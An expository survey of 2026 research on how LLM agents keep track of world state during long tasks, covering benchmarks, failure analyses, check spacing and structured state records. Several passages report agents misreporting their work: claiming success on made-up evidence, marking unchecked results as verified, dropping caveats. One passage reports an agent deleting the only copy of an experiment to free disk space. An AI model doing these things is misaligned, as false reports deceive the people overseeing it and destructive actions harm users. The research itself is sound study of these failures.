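*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent's beliefs about the layout of three connected rooms with four objects in each. The agent explored by turning, looking and walking up to objects it could see, and after each step it had to write a map of everything it had seen so far. In one version it received short descriptions, such as a chair being near and to the front left, and in the other it received images. The table gives scores for positions on the map, in per cent.

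| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly seen objects | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Known objects placed no worse than a step earlier | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Final map | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |

The objects did not move during this part of the experiment, yet in about a third or more of the checks, the agent placed a known object less accurately than it had one step before. Some of these changes may have been tiny, because any loss of accuracy counted. But the final maps were also less accurate than the models' first impressions of the objects, so the models were overwriting correct information with errors.

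Unlike Song and Cai, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the true map. With it, the models scored about 95 per cent on questions about the rooms, compared with 46 to 82 per cent when they had explored for themselves. So in this task the models could use a correct map well, and most of their trouble came from building one.

In another test, the models did slightly worse when they had to write out their own map before answering than when they answered directly. They could evidently work out things from their context that they left off the map. The written map therefore understates what a model knows, which is a reason to be careful with all such scores. This may matter less for Song and Cai's agents, whose planner relied on the written record.

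Zhang and colleagues then secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the agent back to find out what had changed. With text, both models found nearly all the changes. With images, they often failed to notice that an object had turned. Even after looking again, GPT-5.2 kept the old direction on its map for 69 per cent of these objects and Gemini 3 Pro for 51 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia, but both models were also bad at seeing which way an object faced, so they may have kept the old direction because they couldn't see the new one.

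Three people took the same test on a few of the rooms. With images, they answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.2 managed 46 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 57 per cent. The gap was much smaller with text. The people scored 87 per cent, GPT-5.2 72 per cent and Gemini 82 per cent. Remembering where things are in a few rooms is an everyday skill, unlike blindfold chess, which very few people can play.

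### Wrong after a single step

An agent's belief can also go wrong in a single update, even with no earlier errors. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the true current state of a software system, a command, and the code that carries out the command. The models had to predict the system's reply and every change to its state, and a program compared the predicted state with the real one.

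The models predicted the state almost perfectly when nothing changed, but their accuracy fell sharply when something did. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state right in 22 per cent of cases with one or two changes, 8.5 per cent with three to six, and 4 per cent with seven or more.

These figures probably understate the models' ability. The models answered without extended reasoning, and their answers had to match exactly, although some changes depend on things like the computer's clock, which the given state may not contain. The results still fit Song and Cai's picture in one respect, because a model can predict the system's reply correctly but get the new state wrong. An agent that sees only plausible replies then gets no warning of the error. *World Agent* (2026) describes a longer test of the same ability, in which a model must keep a whole world running while a program scores its state against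 a fixed ground truth.

### Do stronger models move the boundary or remove it?

Song and Cai ran parts of the grid with three other models and conclude that stronger models move the boundary but don't remove it. The table gives success rates in per cent and the number of units at which a model would solve half of the puzzles that have one precondition. The percentages for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B follow from the effect sizes they report.

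| Model | 10 units, 1 precondition | 10 units, 6 preconditions | 20 units, 1 precondition | Boundary (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 20 | 0 | 0 | below 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80 | 10 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92 | 58 | 46 | 18.9 |

The boundary does not follow the models' general strength. GPT-4o mini is the smaller and weaker version of GPT-4o, but its boundary is further out, even though GPT-4o did better with 10 units and six preconditions. The boundaries for these two models are also rough, because they are read off a straight line between the results for 10 and 20 units. The same method would put Haiku's boundary at 15, close to GPT-4o's. A drop from 92 to 46 per cent as the puzzle doubles in size is also rather gradual for a cliff.

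All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on stronger models, and also includes Haiku 4.5. A Petri net is a simple model of a process such as a production line. It has places that hold tokens, and each action removes tokens from some places and adds them to others, so the state is the number of tokens in each place. The models had to answer questions such as the fewest actions needed to collect a certain number of tokens in one place, how many different states can be reached within a given number of actions, or whether the process can get stuck.

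| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9 | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning effort | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |

Haiku did about as well as guessing on the hard questions, which would score about 25 per cent, while the best models still got most answers right. More reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results as much as one might expect from a new generation of models. When Koussios and colleagues made the nets larger in small steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy mostly declined smoothly, without the sudden drop that Haiku showed in StatefulPuzzle. The test scores final answers, not beliefs held during a task, so it can't show whether a model first lost track of the state or reasoned about it wrongly.

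In Theory of Space, too, GPT-5.2's performance declined gradually as the world grew. When it explored a text world for itself, it answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly with two rooms, 72 per cent with three and 66 per cent with four. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 78 and 82 per cent at all three sizes.

Better models and more reasoning can thus greatly delay failure, and performance can decline gradually. There is no sign yet that they prevent failure altogether. On StateBench's longest lists of swaps and dependent assignments, even GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than chance.

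## Recorded agent runs: where errors enter and what they do to reliability

In a simulated puzzle, a program can compare an agent's beliefs with the true state at every step. On a real computer or website, usually no program tracks the whole state, so researchers read the records of finished runs and judge where each one went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. At step 2, the command to change folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

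A lack of output can also mislead an agent in the opposite direction. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that saved a list of files to a new file, saw nothing on the screen, and answered that there were no files, although a command that sends its output to a file normally prints nothing. In both runs, the agent could have checked the actual state with one more command.

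### Lengthening a task until agents fail

Wang, Bai and colleagues built a test called HORIZON to find out how long a task can get before agents fail. They measure a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it, so retrying the same click 50 times doesn't make the task longer. Buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site, for instance, takes at least eight actions. They lengthen tasks by adding steps that no solution can skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or by joining several independent tasks into one.

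GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 36.3 per cent of their 3,132 runs across four domains. The last column shows the share of failures that an automated judge attributed to bad planning.

| Domain | Success rate | Where success collapses | Bad planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | After very little lengthening | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 40.3% | After more lengthening | 36.7% |
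| Databases | 36.9% | After more lengthening | 79.3% |
| Simulated robot arms | 42.2% | From the first extension | 94.9% |

In the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6 per cent on the shortest tasks to 40.7, 25.9 and then 7.4 per cent as the tasks got longer. Claude's fell from 96.3 to 3.7 per cent. If each extension had added one independent part as hard as the shortest task, GPT-5-mini would still have completed about 74 per cent of the longest tasks.

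The set-up may explain why it did so much worse. The agent received the positions of three cubes and wrote its entire plan before the arms moved. It saw nothing while the plan ran, so it had to work out in advance where every cube and gripper would be, like a blindfold player calculating a long combination. One failed plan had an arm pick up a cube and then try to grasp another while still holding the first. The model may have planned badly or lost track of the gripper.

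For websites and the operating system, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run. Some of those successes may have been lucky, so the success rate would probably have dropped a little even if the tasks had not been made longer.

### What the failures are blamed on

HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, bad planning, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and memory limits. Two experts classified the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge, a language model, had an agreement of 0.84 with one human annotator. The judge can evidently reproduce one person's classifications, but the experts' disagreement shows that the right category is often debatable.

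Bad planning was the most common cause of failure for both models, accounting for 64.9 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5 per cent of Claude's. Memory limits caused 18.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2 per cent of Claude's, which more often came from the environment (32.5 per cent) or misunderstood instructions (16.5 per cent). Wang, Bai and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that forgotten constraints are one of the dominant problems. Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together caused 20.8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6 per cent of Claude's. Subtracting memory limits leaves at most 2.5 and 4.4 per cent for forgotten constraints.

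None of the seven categories corresponds to losing track of the state. Failing to notice that a command did not work falls under "environment", and acting on an outdated picture of the state may fall under "planning". In one run, the agent read the amount it needed to report, $365.42 for the latest cancelled order, and then left to browse video games. It kept returning to the orders and leaving again until it ran out of steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues class this run as accumulated error, but they describe a nearly identical one as a loss of working memory.

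Zhao and colleagues used categories that address the question more directly. They studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models available in 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked each run. In 30.7 per cent of the failures, the decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, as in the run with the wrong folder. Another 14.9 per cent came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, and 24.0 per cent from lacking necessary knowledge. Perhaps a quarter to a third of these failures therefore began with a false picture of the world, although some of the false assumptions were about what the user wanted.

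### Early mistakes and late symptoms

In half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, but signs of it had appeared in only half of the runs by about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The typical error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

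An agent or tool noticed a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the underlying false belief or other error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A blindfold master who loses track of the position rebuilds it from the start.

These figures depend on Claude, which read each run and filled in a form with 38 fields. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of how well Claude agrees with people using the same form, but they compared its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. Claude and the human labels placed the crucial step within one step of each other 59 per cent of the time, which is reasonable for a task that models find hard. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to find the first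 mistake in long runs, and even the best model agreed with the human annotators in fewer than a third of the runs.

Some failures in such collections originate outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs and had people label the steps as correct or incorrect. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In Terminal-Bench tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Hard tasks account for part of this difference because they produce more mistakes of every kind. But when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in models' histories, the models became less accurate, so earlier errors probably cause some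 of the later ones.

At these rates, a streak of wrong steps would last only about two steps on average before the agent returned to steps that look sensible. The agent's false picture of the world can easily last longer. In 84.1 per cent of the failed runs in these two groups, the final step looked correct by itself.

### How far an early error spreads

In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai measured the gap between the true state and the state an agent's behaviour implies. They used a fixed procedure to infer from the record of a run what the agent seemed to assume, such as how much of the task was done and what the environment contained. They then compared these assumptions with the simulator, the database or the known answer. Song and Cai don't name the model they tested, which makes the results harder to relate to current agents.

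In their puzzle, Song and Cai varied how deeply later steps depended on earlier ones, and measured how far the implied state moved away from the true one:

| Depth of dependence | Average divergence | Steps until it levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 10.3 |

Increasing the depth from 1 to 2 multiplied the divergence by about 16, but going deeper added almost nothing. The errors spread mostly within about ten steps. If an agent checks its picture of the world every 50 steps, that picture may therefore be as wrong as it will get for most of the steps between an error and the next check.

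Song and Cai describe this pattern as "weak chaos", a physics term for small differences that grow slowly. The measurements don't depend on that interpretation. In a finite puzzle, the divergence must eventually stop growing because there are only so many facts to get wrong. Song and Cai also use "self-organised criticality", which describes how small disturbances in a sandpile can lead to avalanches of all sizes. The errors do cluster in time, but in the simulated shop, a pure version of the mathematical law this idea predicts fitted the cluster sizes less well than more ordinary alternatives.

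They also measured how often an agent takes a valid action while its picture is wrong. An action scores 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and the implied state scores between 0 and 1 for accuracy. When agents drew intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a test of general research questions, the validity score exceeded the accuracy score by 0.857. Validity can't be higher than 1, so accuracy was at most 0.143 at these points. In airline customer service, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. The true gap could be smaller, because the procedure may miss things that an agent knows but hasn't yet used. Even so, a series of valid actions is weak evidence that the agent has the right picture.

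### How "not checked" becomes "verified"

An agent can end up with a false picture even if it first recorded every fact correctly. Agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier work to save space, and Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". Suppose an agent notes that it has copied the customer records but has not checked the copy, then writes in its summary that the copy is verified. The copy may be complete, but an agent that reads the summary no longer sees a reason to check it and may delete the original.

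In a similar run of HyperAgent, a system that divides programming work among several agents, one agent tested a repair to Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. The test opened a window that a person would have had to operate, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem "has been resolved", though it added at the end that the output was "just an example". After receiving this report, the planning agent declared the solution tested, without mentioning the caveat, and ended the task.

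Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on made-up evidence in 26 per cent of failed runs, usually from the point where they stopped recovering. A person reading only the final report would have no reason to doubt the claim. A fluent account of completed checks is therefore weak evidence that the agent ran them, and the user needs to see the test output itself.

An average success rate also doesn't show when an agent fails or what it has done by then. Two agents might each succeed on 80 per cent of invoicing jobs, but if one fails at login, the user loses only a few minutes, while if the other fails after sending half the invoices to the wrong customers, the user has a much bigger problem.

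Even a successful run can do serious harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long experiment, but the build succeeded and the run counted as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all. None was necessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. In 97 per cent of cases, the agent acknowledged no risk.

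### Choosing when to check

Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have addressed the errors in the 95 runs. A separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed the most, at 74 per cent, followed by a task description fixed at the start, at 67 per cent, and checking beliefs against the environment, at 43 per cent. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

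Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, and a test by Zhao and colleagues gave less hopeful results. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge, from the opening part of each run, whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. The model caught 18.2 per cent of the runs that had passed this point when given only the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when also given the requirements. A reviewer with direct access to the files might do better.

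A simple calculation shows how the spacing of checks affects the damage. Suppose an agent has 120 steps to do and a 1 per cent chance at each step of acquiring a false belief. From then on, every step is wasted until a check finds the error, and someone has to redo the wasted steps. A check costs as much as one step and always works. With a check after every $k$ steps and an error chance of $q$ per step, the expected number of wasted steps between two checks is

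$$k - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-q)^j$$

because $(1-q)^j$ is the chance that the agent's picture is still right after $j$ steps. The table gives the totals for the whole job.

| Check after every | Expected wasted steps | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 steps | 50.6 | 1 | 51.6 |
| 60 steps | 30.3 | 2 | 32.3 |
| 30 steps | 16.9 | 4 | 20.9 |
| 15 steps | 9.2 | 8 | 17.2 |
| 5 steps | 3.6 | 24 | 27.6 |

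Checking only once, at the end, uses the most steps here, but checking every five steps is too frequent because the extra checks use more steps than they save. If a check takes $c$ steps and each step has an error chance of $q$, the best spacing is roughly $\sqrt{2c/q}$, which is 14 steps here. With an error chance of 3 per cent, it would be about 8.

The quality of the checks matters as much as their frequency. If each check caught an existing error only 30 per cent of the time, close to the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' monitor, checking every 15 steps would leave about 28 wasted steps instead of 9.

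Evenly spaced checks only make sense when every mistake destroys about the same amount of work. Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder 14 steps after its last check, and the deletion would destroy 500 steps of work if the agent is wrong about the folder. The chance that it is wrong is $1 - 0.99^{14}$, or 13 per cent, so the expected loss is about 66 steps. Looking at the folder first takes one step. An agent should therefore check the world again before any irreversible action, however recently it made a routine check.

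The same applies to repeating an action that seems to have failed. If an agent orders a payment and receives no reply, the payment may still have gone through, so the agent has to check before it sends another. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 test, UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials.

### Why agents still finish long software tasks

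By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, even though they rarely notice their own mistakes. Software work makes up for some of that weakness. An agent that has lost track can reread the current code in the files, and tests and error messages can expose mistakes it missed. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents overlooked 76 per cent of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, yet they solved 72 per cent of the tasks. In Terminal-Bench, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19 per cent.

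Terminal-Bench agents can also read files, so file access alone can't explain that gap. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to feedback. In their software tasks, agents repair faults in existing projects, where a failing test can reveal an error and a passing one can confirm the repair. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, and different mixes of models attempted them.

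Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error about as often in successful runs (74 per cent) as in failed ones (72 per cent). But agents responded to at least one of these signs in time in 92 per cent of the successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of the failed ones. In 71 per cent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

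Better models must also account for much of the progress. The systems that Zhao and colleagues tested, built on models from 2025, solved between 19 and 45 per cent of their Terminal-Bench tasks. Rahman and colleagues tested their error-finding model on a newer set of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents solved 81.8 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. The two versions have different tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but agents in both could read files and run commands. Files and tests help explain why agents do better at software than at many other long tasks, but they can't explain most of the improvement since 2025.

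## Notes, state records and programs that keep the state for the agent

An agent that can reread the files it is working on doesn't have to remember what is in them. But many tasks leave nothing so convenient to reread, and an agent that went through everything again before each step would get little done. Developers therefore have agents work from a written record, which can take four forms:

- Free reasoning: the model writes whatever it likes before each action, and nobody checks it.
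- Notes and summaries: the model writes a short account of what has happened, which often replaces the full history.
- A structured state: the model fills in fixed fields, such as its location and what it is carrying, and updates them after each step. A program or a second call to a model can check the entries.
- A state from outside the model: a program computes the state from recorded events, or the agent reads it afresh from the world.

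### Ten transactions and one mistake

Suppose an agent keeps count of a shop's chairs. In the fourth transaction, a customer returns two chairs, and the agent subtracts them instead of adding them.

| | Transaction | True stock | Agent's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | Sale of 6 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | Delivery of 20 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | Sale of 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | Customer returns 2 | 47 | 43 |
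| 5 | Sale of 12 | 35 | 31 |
| 6 | Delivery of 15 | 50 | 46 |
| 7 | Sale of 8 | 42 | 38 |
| 8 | Staff throw away 3 damaged chairs | 39 | 35 |
| 9 | Sale of 14 | 25 | 21 |
| 10 | Sale of 5 | 20 | 16 |

If someone now orders 18 chairs, the agent will turn down an order that the shop could fill.

With free reasoning, an agent that applies the next transaction to the last total it wrote carries the mistake into every later total. If it adds up the whole list again before answering, it will probably get 20, because it would have to repeat the same slip to get 16. Written steps also let a transformer carry out more updates in a row than it can in a single pass.

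An agent that keeps notes might write "31 chairs in stock, return processed" after the fifth transaction, and the surrounding program might then delete the list of transactions. Any mistake in the note is then permanent, because nobody can find it from the note alone. A summary can also introduce new errors, for example by turning "not checked" into "verified".

In a structured state, the entry after the fourth transaction might read "chairs: 43, last change: −2, reason: customer return". The fixed fields make the mistake easy to catch, though they don't prevent it. A checker with a rule that customer returns must raise the stock would reject the entry, but one that only requires a whole number of chairs would accept it.

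A program that adds up the transactions gets 20, and the agent's mistake never enters the record. But the list of transactions may be wrong. If the lorry in the sixth transaction brought 12 chairs and someone typed 15, the program's total is three too high, and only counting the chairs will show that there are 17.

### Writing down the state before each action

Many agents follow ReAct, a scheme in which the model writes a thought before each action. The thought is usually about what to do next, such as picking up a spray bottle. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model reflect on its current state in relation to its goal. For example, it might write that it is at cabinet 2 and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to putting one on the toilet. The table shows the share of 134 household tasks that agents completed in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation.

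| Model | No written reasoning | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

The model relies heavily on what the thought says, so a false thought can outweigh correct observations that are still in the context. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's choice of action, which is zero when the model is certain and higher when it spreads its probability over more actions. The average was 1.23 without a thought and 0.30 with one. In one run, the agent took a soap bottle out of a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet for a bar of soap. It got stuck in a loop until the task failed. The agent also failed some tasks with ReAct that it solved without written reasoning.

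Stating the current situation alone didn't help. Llama 3.1 8B solved 28.4 per cent of the household tasks this way, about the same as with ReAct. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, it solved 13.3 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for ReAct and 33.2 per cent for ReflAct. One run shows how comparing the situation with the goal helps. The agent had to cool a lettuce and tried to use the fridge while standing at the countertop, and the simulator replied that nothing had happened. Although the agent already had its location, only then did it relate this to the task, writing that it was at the countertop and needed to be at the fridge. It then went to the fridge.

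In *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), the model filled in fixed fields before each action for its goal, its location, what it was carrying and where it had been, then wrote a thought. With GPT-3.5, success on ALFWorld rose from 64 per cent under ReAct to 77 per cent, and the average number of steps fell from 31.5 to 19.1. Rozanov and Rei then left out some of the fields to see which mattered. The next table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five open-weight models on ALFWorld, an online shop and a crafting game.

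| Written before each action | Household tasks | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 19 | 27 |
| State | 51 | 31 | 22 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58 | 26 | 23 |
| State and thought | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal, state and thought | 66 | 28 | 31 |

On the household tasks, repeating the goal accounted for nearly all of the improvement over ReAct, and the state fields added almost nothing. In the crafting game, writing the state along with the thought raised success by 11 points. In the shop, writing the state worked best without a thought. Writing down the state can evidently help, but these averages don't give a general rule for when it will.

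The written state was also often wrong. Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that worked out the true state from the actions that the simulator accepted. After "go to fridge 1", for example, it set the location to fridge 1. GPT-3.5's entries matched the program's 88 per cent of the time. Rozanov and Rei used the program only for grading, but it could have kept the record instead of GPT-3.5.

### Summaries, formats and maps

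*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own record of the state with a correct one from a program. The agents played the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, and their score was the share of disks that ended on the target peg. They saw the full history, a summary of at most 25 tokens that the same model updated after each move, or a summary that a program took directly from the simulator.

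| Model | Full history | Model's summary | Program's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Replacing the history with DeepSeek's own summary raised its score by 0.14, and correcting the summary raised it by another 0.08. Even with the correct position, DeepSeek still fell 0.43 short of a perfect score. Losing track of the disks can't explain that gap, so the model must have misread the position, misapplied the rules or chosen bad moves. The smallest model could not use the correct summary at all.

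Summaries suit the Tower of Hanoi because a few words can give the complete state. It is less obvious what to record in Messenger, a game in which the agent must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it had no message yet and that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby, but left out their distances. In another set of games, weaker models sometimes noted that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stopped because they treated the task as finished.

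The format of the record also affects performance. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on the Tower of Hanoi when the position was written in ordinary sentences, 0.27 when it was written as a dictionary (a list of labelled entries), and 0.22 when it was written as a grid of numbers. The grid used −1 for an empty place, which some models treated as a disk. DeepSeek did slightly better with the dictionary than with sentences, though the difference could be due to chance. Turning an agent's notes into a tidy data structure may therefore make them harder for the agent to use.

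In one task of the map experiment, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had to find an object and pick it up. It succeeded 24 per cent of the time with a text summary and 68 per cent when it also drew its own map in text characters. When a program supplied a correct map instead, the rate fell to 16 per cent. Wong and colleagues think the benefit comes from drawing the map, because the model has to work out step by step where everything is. They also suggest that the program's symbols may have been unfamiliar to the model. In the simplest task, walking to an object, drawing a map lowered the same model's success rate from 96 to 60 per cent.

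An accurate table did not replace reasoning for Mouseli and Moayedi's small models either, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made good use of the true map in Theory of Space. Larger models may be better at reading a record they did not write.

The chess program in *A Harness for LLM Chess* keeps the game state entirely outside the model. It applies each move to its own board, gives the model the current position every turn, and rejects illegal moves so that the model has to try again. The developer gives no success rates, but says models still made claims about the position that were odd enough to make it worth checking the logs to see whether they had received the board. The program also keeps each model's earlier reasoning in its context, so a plan from move 8 is still there on move 12, when it may no longer suit the position.

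### Checking the record before using it

A record that the model writes for itself is accurate only if the model updates it correctly, so Luo and colleagues added a checker. Their system, PoS, keeps a record of relevant objects, their condition and how they are related, with the source of each entry and how confident the agent is in it. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, the agent proposes a new version of the record. A second call to the same model checks for entries that contradict each other or the latest observation, and the agent then revises the record.

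PoS also checks whether the agent is getting anywhere. An agent can have a perfectly consistent picture and still keep opening the same drawer. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping and detect it with a health score over the last few steps:

$$\mathcal{H} = 1 - \max_{X}\left[P_X \max(S, R)\right]$$

$P_X$ is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout, where $X$ is either facts to find out or things to do. $S$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same situation recurs. Suppose an agent's one remaining job has stayed undone for five steps ($P = 1$), four of those steps made no progress ($S = 0.8$), and the situation recurred half the time ($R = 0.5$). The score is then 0.2. When the score falls to a set threshold, PoS prompts the agent, for example, to avoid the repeated step or look for new evidence.

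The next table compares PoS with an agent that simply sees the full history, and with versions of PoS that lack one of the two safeguards. LOCA-Bench is a set of tasks whose environment descriptions can be very long. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| | ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7 | 93.3 | 43.6 | 62.9 |
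| PoS without consistency check | 73.9 | 94.8 | 44.6 | 62.7 |
| PoS without recovery from trapping | 73.1 | 92.5 | 48.2 | 65.7 |
| PoS | 88.8 | 97.0 | 56.4 | 70.9 |

On LOCA-Bench, almost all of the gain from keeping a structured record depended on the consistency check. A third model, Kimi-K3, did slightly worse with the unchecked record (67.4 per cent) than with the full history (69.7). On ALFWorld, the stronger GLM-5.3 already solved 125 of the 134 tasks from the history alone, and PoS added only five more.

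Luo and colleagues also tested methods that shorten the history. One of them, PACE, adjusts how much detail it keeps about earlier steps based on what it predicts the next action will need. On LOCA-Bench it scored 25 to 28 points lower than keeping the full history, so it must often have dropped details that mattered. But a long history also became a problem. When the environment descriptions reached 256,000 tokens, PoS scored 11 to 16 points higher than the best other method.

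These gains required many more tokens. On RCA-100, in which agents look for the cause of faults in online services, PoS helped Qwen3.7-Plus solve 40 of 103 cases instead of 25, but used about 1.8 million tokens per case instead of 356,000. Only about a sixth of those 1.8 million tokens went into choosing and taking actions. An agent with the full history could have made five attempts at each case with the same total number of tokens, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether that would have worked as well.

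### Going back without forgetting why

Sometimes an error is discovered only after the agent has done a lot of work that depends on it. The surrounding program can restore an earlier copy of the files, but if the agent also loses what it has learned since that copy was made, it may make the same mistake again. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the files but keeps a record of everything the agent has tried.

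The BeliefWeaver system lists possible explanations for a failure, with a repair for each. It tests an explanation by running a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the files, and a model judges whether the output fits the explanation. Only an explanation that passes this test can guide the next attempt. A verifier then scores the result. If the score has improved, the system keeps the new files. Otherwise, it restores the old ones.

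Each explanation starts with even odds of being worth pursuing, and each relevant piece of evidence multiplies those odds by some factor. If a failed attempt halved the odds, for example, the probability would fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 after one failure and 1 in 5 after two. A failure can also lower the odds of related explanations the agent has not tried yet.

On 113 command-line tasks, BeliefWeaver raised the average score from 48.6 to 53.7 per cent, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model in both conditions. Simpler additions, mainly saving copies and returning to them when an attempt failed, raised it to 51.5 per cent without the belief record. More than half of the gain may therefore come from being able to undo mistakes, and the belief record's contribution is less certain. The agent needed 13 per cent fewer steps, but BeliefWeaver made about 33 extra model calls per task to manage the explanations.

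Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work without a verifier and reliable copies, both of which are common in programming. But an agent that has sent an email or a payment can't restore the world to its earlier state, however good its record of what went wrong.

### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, twice the number at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, without a mistake in 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.

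A program collected answers for each move until one of them was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position on to the next call. Suppose that each answer is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner must lead by $k$ votes, the chance of getting through $s$ moves is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

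For 20 disks, this gives:

| Wrong answers | No vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
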